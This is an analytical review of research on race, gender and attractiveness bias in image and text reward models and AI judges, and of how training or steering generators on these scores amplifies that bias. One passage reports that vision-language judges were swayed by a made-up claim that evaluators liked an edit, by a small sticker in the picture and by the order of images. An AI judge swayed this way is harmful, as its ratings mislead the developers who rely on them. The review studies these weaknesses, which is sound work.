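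The edits overlap more than the list of attributes suggests. "Attractive" is a yes-or-no label that annotators gave to celebrity photographs, and an edit that makes a face more attractive by this standard may also make it younger, slimmer or more made up, as the researchers acknowledge. For PickScore, "attractive", "young", "oval face", "arched eyebrows" and "wearing lipstick" all had correlations between 0.51 and 0.64, as one would expect if the edits overlapped. The audit therefore shows that the models reward a cluster of features that includes youth and, in PickScore's case, features associated with women, but it can't establish that they reward attractiveness itself.

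A reward model can favour feminine features in a plain portrait and still score male pilots higher than female ones, so this result need not contradict the bonus for men in the matched-image audit. The two audits used different prompts and pictures.

ImageReward's strongest correlation is with the attribute "narrow eyes", and Abdel Magid and colleagues found that the same model ranked Asian people lowest. The two results may be connected, but "narrow eyes" doesn't measure race, and people also narrow their eyes when they smile or squint. Making the same edit to faces from several groups could test this.

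### Captions and real photographs

A neutral caption such as "a photo of a face" might cause the effect if the models associate captioned portraits with attractive people. Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, a caption naming the edited attribute, and a detailed description of each picture written by a language model. The correlation with "attractive" persisted in PickScore, MPS and both versions of HPS. Detailed captions tended to weaken it, perhaps because they gave the models more to compare with the picture, and they removed it in ImageReward.

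The researchers suggest that ImageReward is less affected because its annotators' instructions put less weight on personal taste. This is plausible, but the effect of the instructions is hard to separate from that of other differences, such as the starting model. The starting model can't fully explain the result, because HPSv3, like ImageReward, doesn't start from CLIP and still has a correlation of 0.52.

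Editing can also leave flaws in a picture, and a reward model might be reacting to these. To rule this out, the researchers scored unedited photographs, mainly with HPSv3 because its training had included real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with both the 1-to-5 attractiveness ratings in SCUT-FBP5500 and the yes-or-no attractiveness label in CelebA-HQ, so attractiveness accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores in each dataset.

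They then used LASSO, a form of regression that drops the least useful predictors first as a penalty increases, to compare how well the 40 CelebA-HQ attributes predict HPSv3's scores. "Attractive" stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next strongest predictors, "wearing hat" and "oval face", dropped out at 0.25. So HPSv3's scores follow attractiveness more closely than any other labelled attribute.

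Real photographs have no editing flaws, but their quality still varies, which could explain differences in scores. A film star at a premiere may have a better photographer and better lighting than someone in a snapshot, and the list of attributes includes neither. The agreement between edited and unedited pictures is still better evidence than either result alone, because neither editing flaws nor differences between photographers can explain both results.

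In ordinary use, pictures differ in many other ways that also affect their scores. The researchers generated another 50,000 faces with five current and older generators and estimated their attractiveness with a separate model. Estimated attractiveness correlated positively with the scores of the four most affected reward models in all 20 combinations of generator and reward model. The correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35, much lower than the figures for the edited portraits.

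In one pair of pictures, the effect of attractiveness on the scores outweighed image quality. Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, drew an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth. GPT-Image-2, a far better generator from 2026, redrew the face as unattractive and without obvious flaws. PickScore gave the older picture 20.52 and the newer one 20.03. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap predicts that about 62% of people would choose the older picture. HPSv2.1 scored them 0.30 and 0.26, which on its usual scale predicts about 98%. The researchers chose the pair as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

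### The LAION aesthetic predictor

LAION, the non-profit organisation behind LAION-5B, used its aesthetic predictor to select training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion, and researchers still use the predictor to evaluate image generators. Its scores can therefore affect who appears in the training data and which outputs are judged successful.

In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.2 billion images that had scored at least 4.5. Only about 625,000 of these, or one in 1,900, reached 6.5, a threshold often used in research to select high-quality images. For each identity term on a list, the researchers calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the term's appearance in a caption and the image's inclusion in the top group. A positive PMI means that images with the term in their captions reached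 6.5 more often than average.

"Woman" and "women" had the highest value of all the terms. Images passed less often than average if their captions mentioned men or LGBTQ people. They passed more often if their captions mentioned Hindus, Buddhists or Christians, and less often if they mentioned Jews or Muslims.

Some of these results are based on very few pictures. In the top group, 15,706 captions mention women, but only 102 contain "gay" or "gays", 20 "lesbian" or "lesbians" and nine "transgender" or "transgenders". The terms for White and Latino people both had a PMI of −0.95, so images with these words passed at roughly 40–50% of the average rate, depending on the base of the logarithm. But the result for White people is based on 9,617 images, and the one for Latino people on only 26. As noted earlier, the word "White" in a caption often doesn't refer to a person's race.

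This audit compares captions, not matched pictures of people, so it can't separate the effect of who is in a picture from the effect of what kind of picture it is. The lower-scoring images came mainly from online shops, stock-photo agencies and web hosts. Over half of the top group came from 25 websites, many of them used by artists and photographers to show or sell their work. If portraits of women are more common on those sites, the predictor could let through more women because it favours that style of photography. The training data would contain more pictures of women either way, but the remedy would depend on the cause.

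Taylor and colleagues interpret the result as a male gaze, the habit in Western art of depicting women for the pleasure of male viewers. Their figures for paintings fit this interpretation less well. In a collection of 81,444 works, 4.9% of portraits reached a score of 6.5, but only 0.2% of nudes did. The predictor's bias toward realistic portraits, landscapes and city scenes explains more of their findings than a bias toward women's bodies would. This bias is also cultural. Of 249,351 works from New York's Metropolitan Museum of Art, 177 reached 6.5, and none of them were African, Native American, Oceanian or Islamic.

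### Who supplied the aesthetic ratings

The predictor is a small model that converts a CLIP embedding into an expected rating from 1 to 10. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, trained it on three sets of ratings.

| Dataset | Images | Who rated them | Median ratings per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Visual Analysis | 255,530 photographs | Members of an English-language photography contest site | 201 |
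| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 generated images | 294 AI enthusiasts | 1 |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 web images | 18 AI enthusiasts | 1 |

In the second dataset, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. According to its documentation, most participants probably lived in the United States and Europe. For most images in the last two datasets, the target score is one person's opinion. Taylor and colleagues found that Schuhmann chose the model's design and data mix partly by looking at the results and following his own taste.

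The ratings also measure different things. Contest members judged how good a photograph was for a given theme, such as skyscapes, while the other two groups rated images without a theme. Photographs for themes with negative emotions, such as fear, tended to get lower ratings. The photographs that members disagreed on most were often unconventional, and averaging the ratings hides that disagreement.

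The aesthetic predictor learned from people's preferences, in the form of ratings instead of choices between two images. LAION describes its target as how much people like an image. In their attribute audit, Mannering and colleagues nonetheless treat the predictor and CLIP as controls trained without human preference data. Because "attractive" wasn't among the five strongest attributes for either, they conclude that the pattern emerges only from training on human preferences.

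The comparison therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that training on people's judgments doesn't always make attractiveness the strongest attribute. The kind of judgment and the kind of picture probably matter, since contest photographs of landscapes provide little information about which faces people like. The contrast between the predictor and the preference models is also less clear than it looks, because the published table lists only the five strongest attributes for each model. The predictor's fifth attribute has a correlation of −0.31, so "attractive" could have a correlation of up to about 0.31, similar to ImageReward's 0.30, and still not be listed.

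Although the researchers see no clear pattern in the predictor's five strongest correlations, four of them point towards features more common in pictures of women: blond hair, earrings, arched eyebrows and no moustache. This agrees with the audit of captions. The result comes from edited versions of the same faces, so differences between websites do not affect it.

CLIP, the only remaining control trained without preference data, shows the opposite pattern. With the caption "a photo of a face", it gave more masculine faces higher scores, which fits earlier evidence that it treats men as the default. According to the paper's text, CLIP's strongest correlations are with attributes associated with women, but the table shows that its scores correlate negatively with heavy makeup, lipstick and necklaces and positively with "male" (0.28).

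### Vision-language models as judges

Developers increasingly replace these specialised models with general vision-language models, which can rate a picture by following written instructions. The general models don't need their own dataset of choices between images, though they have usually been trained on other kinds of human feedback.

*MJ-Bench* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of the two kinds of judge. The researchers edited pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study to vary age, race, gender and, for occupations, nationality and religion. They assumed that an unbiased judge would give every version the same score. One measure is the percentage of pairs whose scores differ by less than a set threshold. Another, the normalised dispersion score, is 1 minus the ratio of the scores' standard deviation to their mean, shown here as a percentage. On both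 measures, higher values mean more even scores.

| Judge | Pairs with nearly equal scores | Normalised dispersion score |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 31.0% | 66.5 |
| ImageReward | 40.9% | 73.7 |
| HPSv2.1 | 55.0% | 77.9 |
| CLIP | 57.4% | 76.3 |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 61.4% | 85.7 |
| InternVL-Chat 1.5 | 25.4% | 69.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.7% | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 82.5 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 83.7% | 70.4 |

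Chen and colleagues conclude that vision-language models give more accurate feedback about bias than the specialised scoring models. The table only partly supports this, since one vision-language model, InternVL, has the lowest percentage of equal pairs and another, LLaVA, has the highest.

LLaVA's result also shows a weakness in the measure, because a judge that can barely tell pictures apart will give different people similar scores too. On a separate test of whether judges could tell which picture fitted a prompt, LLaVA was right 22.0% of the time with ties counted as errors and 50.8% with ties excluded. It must therefore have tied more than half of the pairs and done no better than chance on the rest. PickScore rarely gave ties on that test, which may be one reason it looks so uneven here.

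The dispersion score changes when the same number is added to every score. Scores of 1 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives a dispersion score of 50. Adding 10 to both raises it to about 92, although the gap between them is unchanged. In a Bradley-Terry reward model, only the gap between scores is meaningful, so comparisons with judges that rate on a fixed scale depend on how the researchers rescaled the scores.

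Neither measure shows which group a judge favours. The judges were also asked how likely it was that the person had the occupation, so a judge whose answers matched accurate employment statistics would count as biased. All the judges in the table are now old.

More recent audits cover newer judges but don't examine how they rate pictures of different people. Huang and colleagues tested five judges, including versions of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, and found that a made-up claim that most evaluators liked an edit raised every judge's ratings. A small sticker in the picture changed ratings more than adjustments to the whole image did. Swapping the order of two pictures reversed up to 60.9% of decisions, while repeating the same question reversed at most 10.5%. The audit did not vary race or gender, but its results suggest that a test that does should also vary the order of the pictures. If a judge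 always saw the White person first, a preference for the first picture would look like a racial preference.

The judges also differed in how much their ratings varied by chance. On repeated ratings of the same picture, Gemini 3.5's score typically changed by about 1.4 points out of 10, and the Qwen model's by 0.2 to 0.3. A half-point difference between two pictures would therefore mean little from Gemini but probably something from Qwen. This noise averages out over hundreds of matched pictures, so a consistent gap between groups would still be detectable.

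*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether a stereotype can outweigh a factual mistake when metrics score pictures. Each test has a neutral prompt, a correct picture of a less typical example and a more typical picture that gets one detail wrong. The tests about people cover stereotypes that link religion, nationality and sexual orientation with wealth, intellect, morality, power and civility. One prompt describes an uneducated person in a study with exactly one closed book on the desk. PickScore, ImageReward and HPSv2 all scored the stereotyped picture higher, even though it broke one of the prompt's conditions.

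Reward models and vision-language judges often failed such tests across people, animals and objects, while human annotators followed the prompt more closely. The correct and incorrect pictures scored almost the same on two automatic measures of visual quality, and the same check would strengthen audits of race and gender. But some failures may have a simpler cause than stereotypes. A model that can't count books would choose the wrong picture about half the time even if both showed the same person, so only a failure rate clearly above 50% would be evidence of bias by itself.

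Vision-language models share many human judgments of beauty. *Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (Grandas, Cely-Acosta and colleagues, 2026) had Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok rate 102 photographs of faces that 2,513 people had already rated. The models gave higher ratings than people did but ranked the faces in a similar order. The effects of the pictured person's ethnicity and gender varied between models. The study comes from a company that sells beauty advice, though its main result doesn't obviously promote asking a chatbot for such advice. Because the models rated attractiveness directly, the study doesn't show whether attractiveness also influences their ratings of image quality, as it appears to with the preference models.

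Developers might also ask a judge model to imitate the taste of a particular audience. *AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on such personalised judgments and found that smaller models' assessments showed more stereotyped differences between demographic groups. Including the viewer's identity often made this worse, especially for judgments about emotion. This bias concerns the person looking at the picture, so it could occur even with a landscape.

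## Telling inherited bias from bias added by the labels

A reward model that scores pictures of men above equally good pictures of women may have learned to do so from captions, from people's choices or from both. Testing only the finished model can't show which. Suppose its average score is 0.4 standard deviations higher for men than for women. If the starting model had the same gap, preference training added nothing to it. If the starting model favoured women by 0.2, preference training moved the gap by 0.6 towards men.

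Researchers can separate these sources by changing one ingredient and keeping the others fixed.

| What changes | What stays the same | What a difference in bias shows |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training (before or after) | Starting model and test images | The effect of preference training as a whole |
| Labels | Starting model and training images | The effect of the choices themselves |
| Starting model | Labels and training method | How much of the starting model's bias survives |

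### CLIP before and after preference training

Cai and colleagues compared CLIP with PickScore and two versions of HPSv2. They used FLUX to generate 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, such as East Asian women baking. Each model scored the pictures against a prompt that named the ethnicity and activity but not the gender. They then standardised each model's scores and subtracted the women's average from the men's, so a positive gap means that pictures of men scored higher on average.

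| Model | Man-woman gap | Change from CLIP | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.07 | | |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | +0.68 | below 0.001 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.62 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.41 |

Only HPSv2.0 shifted much. If each gender's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, its gap of 0.60 means that a random picture of a man outscores a random picture of a woman about 66% of the time, compared with 48% for CLIP. The shift towards men appeared in all seven ethnic groups, ranging from +0.57 for White people to +0.85 for Black people. Standardising can change the size of a gap but not its sign, so it can't explain the reversal of CLIP's slight lean towards women.

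PickScore's average change is small because larger changes for different groups partly cancel out. Compared with CLIP, it moved towards men in pictures of Indian people (+0.20) and towards women in pictures of Latino people (−0.25).

Cai and colleagues conclude that these shifts match the preferences in each model's training data. The direction matches for HPSv2.0, but the evidence that HPDv2's annotators preferred men is weak. PickScore's average change is too small to show a match, and HPSv2.1 was trained on a dataset that its developers haven't released.

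The HPSv2.0 result is good evidence that preference training changed the model. It doesn't show that annotators preferred pictures of men, because the better generators in HPDv2 may have produced more of them.

It is also unclear which CLIP model was the baseline. Cai and colleagues call CLIP the shared starting model and cite OpenAI's paper for it, but HPSv2 and PickScore started from OpenCLIP models. If the researchers scored OpenAI's CLIP, part of its difference from HPSv2 and PickScore could come from different pretraining data.

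The attribute-editing audit by Mannering and colleagues provides a second comparison of this kind. CLIP's correlation with "attractive" isn't among its five strongest, the weakest of which has a size of 0.27, so it can't be larger than that. The correlation is at least 0.37 higher in PickScore and at least 0.41 higher in HPSv2.1. The correlation with "wearing lipstick" went from −0.31 in CLIP to 0.51 in PickScore. PickScore therefore scores plain portraits quite differently from CLIP, even though its average gender gap in scenes of activities is almost the same.

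The same doubt about the version of CLIP applies here, but the evidence that the labels added bias is stronger for attractiveness than for gender or race, because people in the ranking experiment also favoured attractive faces.

### Conflicting results for race

For ethnicity, Cai and colleagues used pictures of, for example, "a Latino person" fishing, and scored them with a prompt that said only "a person". They converted each model's average scores for the seven groups into shares that add up to 100%, using a formula called softmax:

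share of a group = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all groups

Equal scores would give each group 14.3%.

| Model | White share | Highest share | Lowest share | Approximate gap in standard deviations, highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 16.1% | White, 16.1% | Indian, 11.3% | 0.35 |
| HPSv2.0 | 10.1% | Middle Eastern, 17.4% | White, 10.1% | 0.55 |
| HPSv2.1 | 12.4% | Latino, 18.1% | Black, 11.1% | 0.49 |
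| PickScore | 15.0% | East Asian, 17.4% | Indian, 10.4% | 0.52 |

The formula is much of the reason the shares look almost equal and the changes from CLIP look tiny. The logarithm of the ratio between two shares recovers the difference in scores, which for HPSv2.0 is log(17.44 ÷ 10.06), or 0.55. The last column is approximate because the shares are averages over 42 activities, but it suggests that HPSv2.0's largest ethnic gap is nearly as large as its gap between men and women.

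The order of the groups is harder to explain. HPSv2.0 ranks White people last, but HPS ranks them first in Abdel Magid and colleagues' matched-image audit. Score normalisation can't explain the reversal, because neither standardising nor softmax changes which group has the higher score. The version of HPS can't explain it either, because White people score below average in both versions that Cai and colleagues tested.

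The images are a more likely cause. The audit used matched sets, whereas FLUX generated each ethnic group from a separate prompt, so clothes, settings and lighting could vary with the group. The prompts also left gender open. Suppose FLUX generated only men for "a Middle Eastern person" and equal numbers of women and men for "a White person". HPSv2.0's preference for men would then raise the Middle Eastern pictures' score by about 0.30 relative to the White pictures, more than half the gap in the table. But a gender imbalance can't explain why HPSv2.1, which has no preference for men, also scores pictures of White people below average.

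The prompts also differ. Cai and colleagues described whole scenes, with details such as a cozy kitchen and warm light, while the audit used short phrases. A long prompt gives the model more to match besides the face. But the audit's order held across very different short prompts, so the wording alone probably isn't the cause. Scoring both sets of images with both sets of prompts would show whether the images or the prompts matter more.

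The audit shows signs of both inherited and added bias. Plain CLIP already tended to rank Black people last, and steering a generator with it also turned some non-White faces White. HPS and PickScore both began from OpenCLIP models of the same size, but PickScore's scores differed less by race than HPS's. This difference probably comes from their preference training, though not necessarily from the annotators' taste.

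### Reversing the labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of the labels by training the same model on the same images with opposite preference labels. Cai and colleagues did this with their FLUX pictures. For each combination of 42 activities and seven ethnic groups, they paired each of 100 pictures of men with each of 100 pictures of women, which gave 2.94 million pairs. They labeled the picture of the man as preferred in every one of these pairs in one dataset, and the picture of the woman in the other. Both datasets also contained 537,660 pairs of pictures without faces from HPDv2. They trained a CLIP model on each dataset with HPSv2's code.

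They then used each reward model to train a video generator for 200 steps and gave it prompts that mentioned activities and ethnic groups but not gender. The generator's gender score is the number of men minus the number of women, divided by the total. A score of 1 means only men, and 0 means equal numbers.

| Labels | Reward model's man-woman gap | Video generator's gender score | Men in the videos |
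|---|---|---|---|
| None (CLIP and the original generator) | −0.07 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Man always wins | +1.53 | 0.96 | 98% |
| Woman always wins | −0.74 | 0.31 | 65% |

The two reward models had the same starting point, pictures and training method, so the labels must explain most of the difference between them. This is direct evidence that labels can bias a reward model and, through it, a generator. Even labels that always favoured women left men in the majority, because the generator started so far from an even split.

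Ordinary labels are very different from these. A 55% preference for men produces a Bradley-Terry gap of only about 0.20. When men always win, a larger gap fits the choices better, so training keeps widening it. About 85% of those pairs also compared a man with a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. In HPDv2, Cai and colleagues could match under 4% of the comparisons to one of their activities, and only some of those pair a man with a woman.

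The researchers also tested the reward models on the collection of pictures they had used for training, which probably inflates the gaps. But the change in the videos shows that the preference extended to new material.

In the experiment, labels that always favoured men moved CLIP by 1.60. HPDv2's ordinary labels moved HPSv2.0 by 0.68, more than two-fifths as far. That is a large shift for a dataset whose annotators favoured men only modestly, if at all, so other influences, such as differences between the generators in HPDv2, are worth investigating.

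The opposite labels also had unequal effects, moving CLIP by 1.60 towards men but only 0.67 towards women. If the labels were the only influence, the two shifts should be about equal. CLIP's existing associations or the added HPDv2 pairs may have favoured one direction, or the two models' scores may vary by different amounts for unrelated reasons. The difference could also be due to chance, since there was only one model for each set of labels.

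A reward model trained on the same pairs with random labels would help to separate these explanations. Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral model because they expected it to reinforce the generator's lean towards men. That makes sense if the aim is to correct the generator, but it leaves the experiment without a control.

The changes in the videos also varied by activity and ethnic group. Training with the first reward model raised the share of men most in activities such as exercising, rowing and cooking. Training with the second raised the share of women most in baking, sleeping and sweeping, and afterwards men made up 55% of the East Asian people shown but 70% of the Black people. The labels did not depend on activity or ethnic group, so they can't explain these differences on their own, which probably come from associations already present in CLIP or the video generator.

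### Different starting models in text

The most careful comparison of starting models covers text reward models, which chatbot developers build from pretrained language models and train on people's choices between written answers. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

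Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively high. Those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The pattern reversed when the models ranked answers to a question about the worst thing. Even when one developer trained reward models on both base models with the same preference data, the Llama version ranked "Freedom" first and the Gemma version ranked "Love" first.

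The language models differed in this way before anyone turned them into reward models. Christian and colleagues showed this with a result from the theory of preference training. Training a language model on a reward r ideally multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where β sets the strength of training, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities can therefore serve as the reward that would turn one model into the other. The researchers gave little weight to words that neither model would use. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

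They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical labels and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training and then levelled off without closing. More data narrowed it further, and closing it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. That amount wasn't enough for a third model, Alibaba's Qwen, which still differed from both. Another team's reward models kept a clear gap between Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's training method deliberately preserves some of the original model's abilities, which may also preserve its values.

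Swapping starting models reveals only the biases on which they differ. If Llama and Gemma both learned from web text to associate nurses with women, the reward models built on them could both inherit that association, and the comparison would not reveal it. The same would be true of two CLIP models trained on similar web data, so this method can underestimate how much bias a reward model inherits.

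### Better text reward models and stereotypes

Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested directly for stereotypes in 27 text reward models and chat models that can be used as reward models. One test pairs a sentence that fits a stereotype with one that contradicts it. Skywork-8B, a highly ranked reward model, scored the stereotyped sentence higher in about 64% of the pairs about gender and 58% of those about occupations. For race and religion, it scored the contradicting sentence higher in 57% and 60% of pairs. Because these biases run in opposite directions, its overall result was close to 50%, which would make it look unbiased.

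Across 24 of the models, those with higher scores on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, tended to be better at recognizing safe and moral answers (a rank correlation of 0.80). They also tended to be better at avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), but RewardBench scores had no clear relationship with gender bias. The correlations for race and religion disappeared among models built on the same family of language models, so the starting model predicted these stereotypes better than the benchmark did. This agrees with Christian and colleagues' results, but it is weaker evidence of inheritance, because developers using different families often use different labels too.

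Gender bias did not closely match either the starting model or the labels. In a second test, the models chose between sentences that differed only in their pronouns. Skywork-8B preferred the male version in about 73% of pairs. INF-ORM-70B is larger, but it also starts from Llama 3.1 and was trained on data derived from Skywork's. It preferred the male version in about 53% of pairs, which is indistinguishable from an even split. Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that such preferences depend largely on the individual training run. They also depend on the wording of the test, since adding an explicit instruction to complete the text reduced Skywork-8B's figure to about 61%.

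### The missing experiment for images

The basic mechanism probably applies to images too, because image reward models also start from pretrained models and receive only brief preference training. The warning about single training runs also applies, because HPSv2.0's shift and the reversed-label results each come from one trained model.

The figure of 100,000 pairs from the text experiments doesn't apply to image datasets. All the main image datasets are larger than that, but most of their pairs don't compare a man with a woman, or people of different races, in otherwise similar pictures, so the number of relevant pairs may be far smaller. The text experiments also measured preferences for words such as "freedom" and "love", which may be easier or harder to change than associations with faces.

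Comparing existing image reward models usually can't separate inherited bias from bias added by the labels, because the models differ in both their starting model and their labels, as PickScore and ImageReward do. The ImageReward paper did train both CLIP and BLIP on the same labels, but it compared only their accuracy.

The missing experiment is to train several starting models on the same set of image preferences and score matched pictures before and after. The two SigLIP models that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained, one with balanced data and one without, would be a useful pair because their pretraining differed in a known way. Each model would need several training runs, some with the original labels and some with random ones. Training time is unlikely to be the obstacle, since PickScore took less than an hour to train.

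A further version could change only the choices between images of men and images of women in HPDv2, so that each gender wins equally often. If HPSv2.0's gap of 0.60 then disappeared, those choices would be the cause. This result still wouldn't show whether the annotators had responded to gender or to quality.

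## What generators produce after training or steering on these scores

Developers use reward scores to select pictures, alter them or train a generator. Any of these uses can turn a small gap in scores into a large imbalance in what people see.

### Why optimisation enlarges small gaps

A generator trained only to raise its score tends to produce the few kinds of picture that score highest. Many training methods therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original generator. A common choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Training then tries to maximise

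average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the original generator

A large β means a weak penalty. The best possible solution is the one that the previous section described for language models:

new probability = original probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best solution, rewrite the objective as a constant minus (1/β) times the KL divergence between the generator and this solution. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so no other generator can do better.

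Suppose the original generator depicts two groups equally often, and pictures of the first group score 0.20 higher, the gap that would result if annotators preferred that group 55% of the time. The formula multiplies the odds of depicting the first group by exp(β × 0.20). With β = 10, that factor is exp(2), or about 7.4, so a 50/50 split becomes about 88/12.

| β | Favoured group's share, starting from 50% | Favoured group's share, starting from 10% |
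|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 5 | 73% | 23% |
| 10 | 88% | 45% |
| 20 | 98% | 86% |

With β = 1, the generator draws the favoured group exactly as often as the annotators chose it. A higher β exaggerates their preference. The last column shows that the same bias can look like a correction if the generator rarely drew the favoured group to begin with.

Two groups with the same average score can also get very different shares of the output. Suppose every picture of one group scores 0, while half the pictures of the other score 0.2 and half score −0.2. With β = 10, the second group gets 79% of the output, because the formula adds far more weight to high-scoring pictures than it takes from low-scoring ones. An audit that reports only average scores would miss this difference.

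Real training stops after a limited number of steps and only approximates this solution, so the formula explains the mechanism better than it predicts particular percentages.

### Selecting, steering and training

When a developer keeps only the highest-scoring of several pictures, the favoured group always wins if the pictures are otherwise equal, but real pictures also differ in pose, lighting and quality. If scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.20 between the groups' average scores gives the favoured group about 55% of the winners when the developer picks from four pictures, and about 62% when picking from a hundred.

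Steering changes one picture at a time. The program calculates which small changes to the starting noise would raise the score, applies them, draws the picture again and repeats. The final picture can show a different person. Training instead affects every picture the generator draws afterwards, including pictures for prompts not used in training.

### Sexualised images after steering

Abdel Magid and colleagues steered three single-step image generators, SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a version of PixArt-α, with a published method called ReNO. It adjusted the noise 100 times for each picture while discouraging departures from ordinary random noise. The prompts were for full-body photos of a man or a woman, with no request for nudity, and many included a race and an everyday activity, such as holding a book or eating a pizza.

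A classifier then rated the sexual content of each picture, and the researchers counted the pictures it rated as anything other than neutral. Steering with PickScore raised the share of such pictures by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 points for men. The largest increase, 25 points, came from combining PickScore with PixArt-α. The share of the visible person that was bare skin, excluding the face, rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men.

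The researchers acknowledge that the classifier might flag a woman more readily than a man in similar clothes. The skin measure is less prone to this problem because it only compares areas of the picture, and it gives much the same result.

Steering with any score might change clothing. As a neutral baseline, the researchers steered with a score that depends only on how much fine detail a picture contains and was not trained on pictures or ratings. The paper's main text says this score rewards fine detail, but its supplement says it penalizes it. The text also gives no numbers for the baseline, so the 19 and 7 points are total changes, with no baseline change subtracted.

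Of the reward models, PickScore caused the largest overall increase. The procedure was the same for all of them except for the weight each was given (0.05 for PickScore, 0.01 for CLIP and 5 for HPS). Because their scores also run on different scales, some of the difference may come from how strongly each one was applied.

People's choices are a plausible source of the effect, since Kirstain and colleagues acknowledge that sexual content remained in the dataset used to train PickScore. But CLIP models associate women with sexual descriptions even before preference training, so PickScore probably inherited part of the effect from CLIP.

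### Perceived race after steering

For a second experiment, the researchers needed pictures of people from different groups that all came from the same neutral prompt. The generators rarely produced these by chance, so for each of 15 occupations and eight combinations of race and gender, the researchers searched for starting noise that would make a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor" show, say, an Asian woman. The search didn't always succeed, but when it did, they steered the resulting picture with the neutral prompt and compared the perceived race before and after steering.

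Steering with HPS turned 89% of the non-White people White, according to the classifier, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for plain CLIP. People who started as White nearly always stayed White. ImageReward also changed the perceived gender of more than 39% of the women to male, and CLIP did so for more than 26%.

The shift toward White faces seems to come from the scores, not just from disturbing the starting noise. The researchers had searched hard for noise that produced an unusual doctor, so almost any disturbance might bring back the generator's usual White one. But if disturbance alone were responsible, steering in reverse, to lower the score, should also have produced White faces. Instead, non-White people tended to stay non-White, and with HPS and ImageReward, more people from other groups became Black.

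The size of the effect is less certain, because the classifier was itself based on CLIP. The researchers took studio portraits of people who had stated their race and gender, averaged CLIP's embeddings for each group, and gave each generated picture the label of the closest average. The classifier had to choose one of four races, even for an ambiguous face. Steering might also brighten or smooth a picture enough to move its embedding towards the White average without changing which race people would assign to the person. This is a particular concern when CLIP does the steering, because similar models are then used to change the picture and to measure the result. The paper's example pictures do show visibly different people, but people would need to label a random sample to confirm the percentages.

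CLIP's 36% shows that a model without any preference training can also steer pictures towards White faces. But the difference between that figure and HPS's 89% doesn't measure what preference training added, because the weights differed and HPS didn't start from the CLIP model that OpenAI released.

### Men and women in trained video models

Cai and colleagues trained a generator on the scores rather than steering it. They started from a distilled version of the video generator VideoCrafter-2, a faster model that other researchers had trained to imitate the slower original. They repeated the distillation once with each of three reward models, adding a reward for each frame's score. The prompts for the gender measurements named an ethnic group and an activity but not a gender.

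On the gender score used in the reversed-label experiment, 1 means only men and 0 means equal numbers.

| Reward model used in training | Its man-woman gap on test pictures | Gender score of the videos | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.80 | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 0.91 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 0.37 | 69% |

Training with HPSv2.0 increased the surplus of men, while training with the other two scores removed much of it. All three changes are statistically significant. Most of the imbalance existed before this training, and men remained the majority in every version.

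Cai and colleagues suggest that the video generators inherited their original surplus of men from the image generators they were built on. The videos used in pretraining don't seem to be the source, since the team found slightly more women than men doing the same 42 activities in WebVid-10M, a large video dataset.

The researchers conclude that the direction and size of the bias in a trained generator come largely from its reward model. Their figures support this for the direction of the average change, but not for its size. HPSv2.0 has by far the largest gap, and training with it multiplied the odds of seeing a man by 2.4. HPSv2.1's gap is a sixth as large, yet training with it divided the odds by 5.8. The exponential formula could explain both changes only if β were about twelve times as large for HPSv2.1 as for HPSv2.0.

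The results for individual ethnic groups do not follow the scores either. PickScore clearly favoured women among Latino people, with a gap of −0.35, but men's share of the Latino people in the videos fell only from 93% to 86%. It favoured men among Indian people, with a gap of +0.15, yet men's share fell from 93% to about 63%, the largest drop of any group.

One reason may be that Cai and colleagues measured the gaps on still pictures from FLUX, a much better generator, and the gaps could differ on blurrier video frames. Another is that averages don't show how widely the scores vary, which can matter a great deal, as in the 79% example. A third possibility is that training moved faces towards features that HPSv2.1 and PickScore reward in portraits, such as youth and attractiveness, which also made more of the people look like women.

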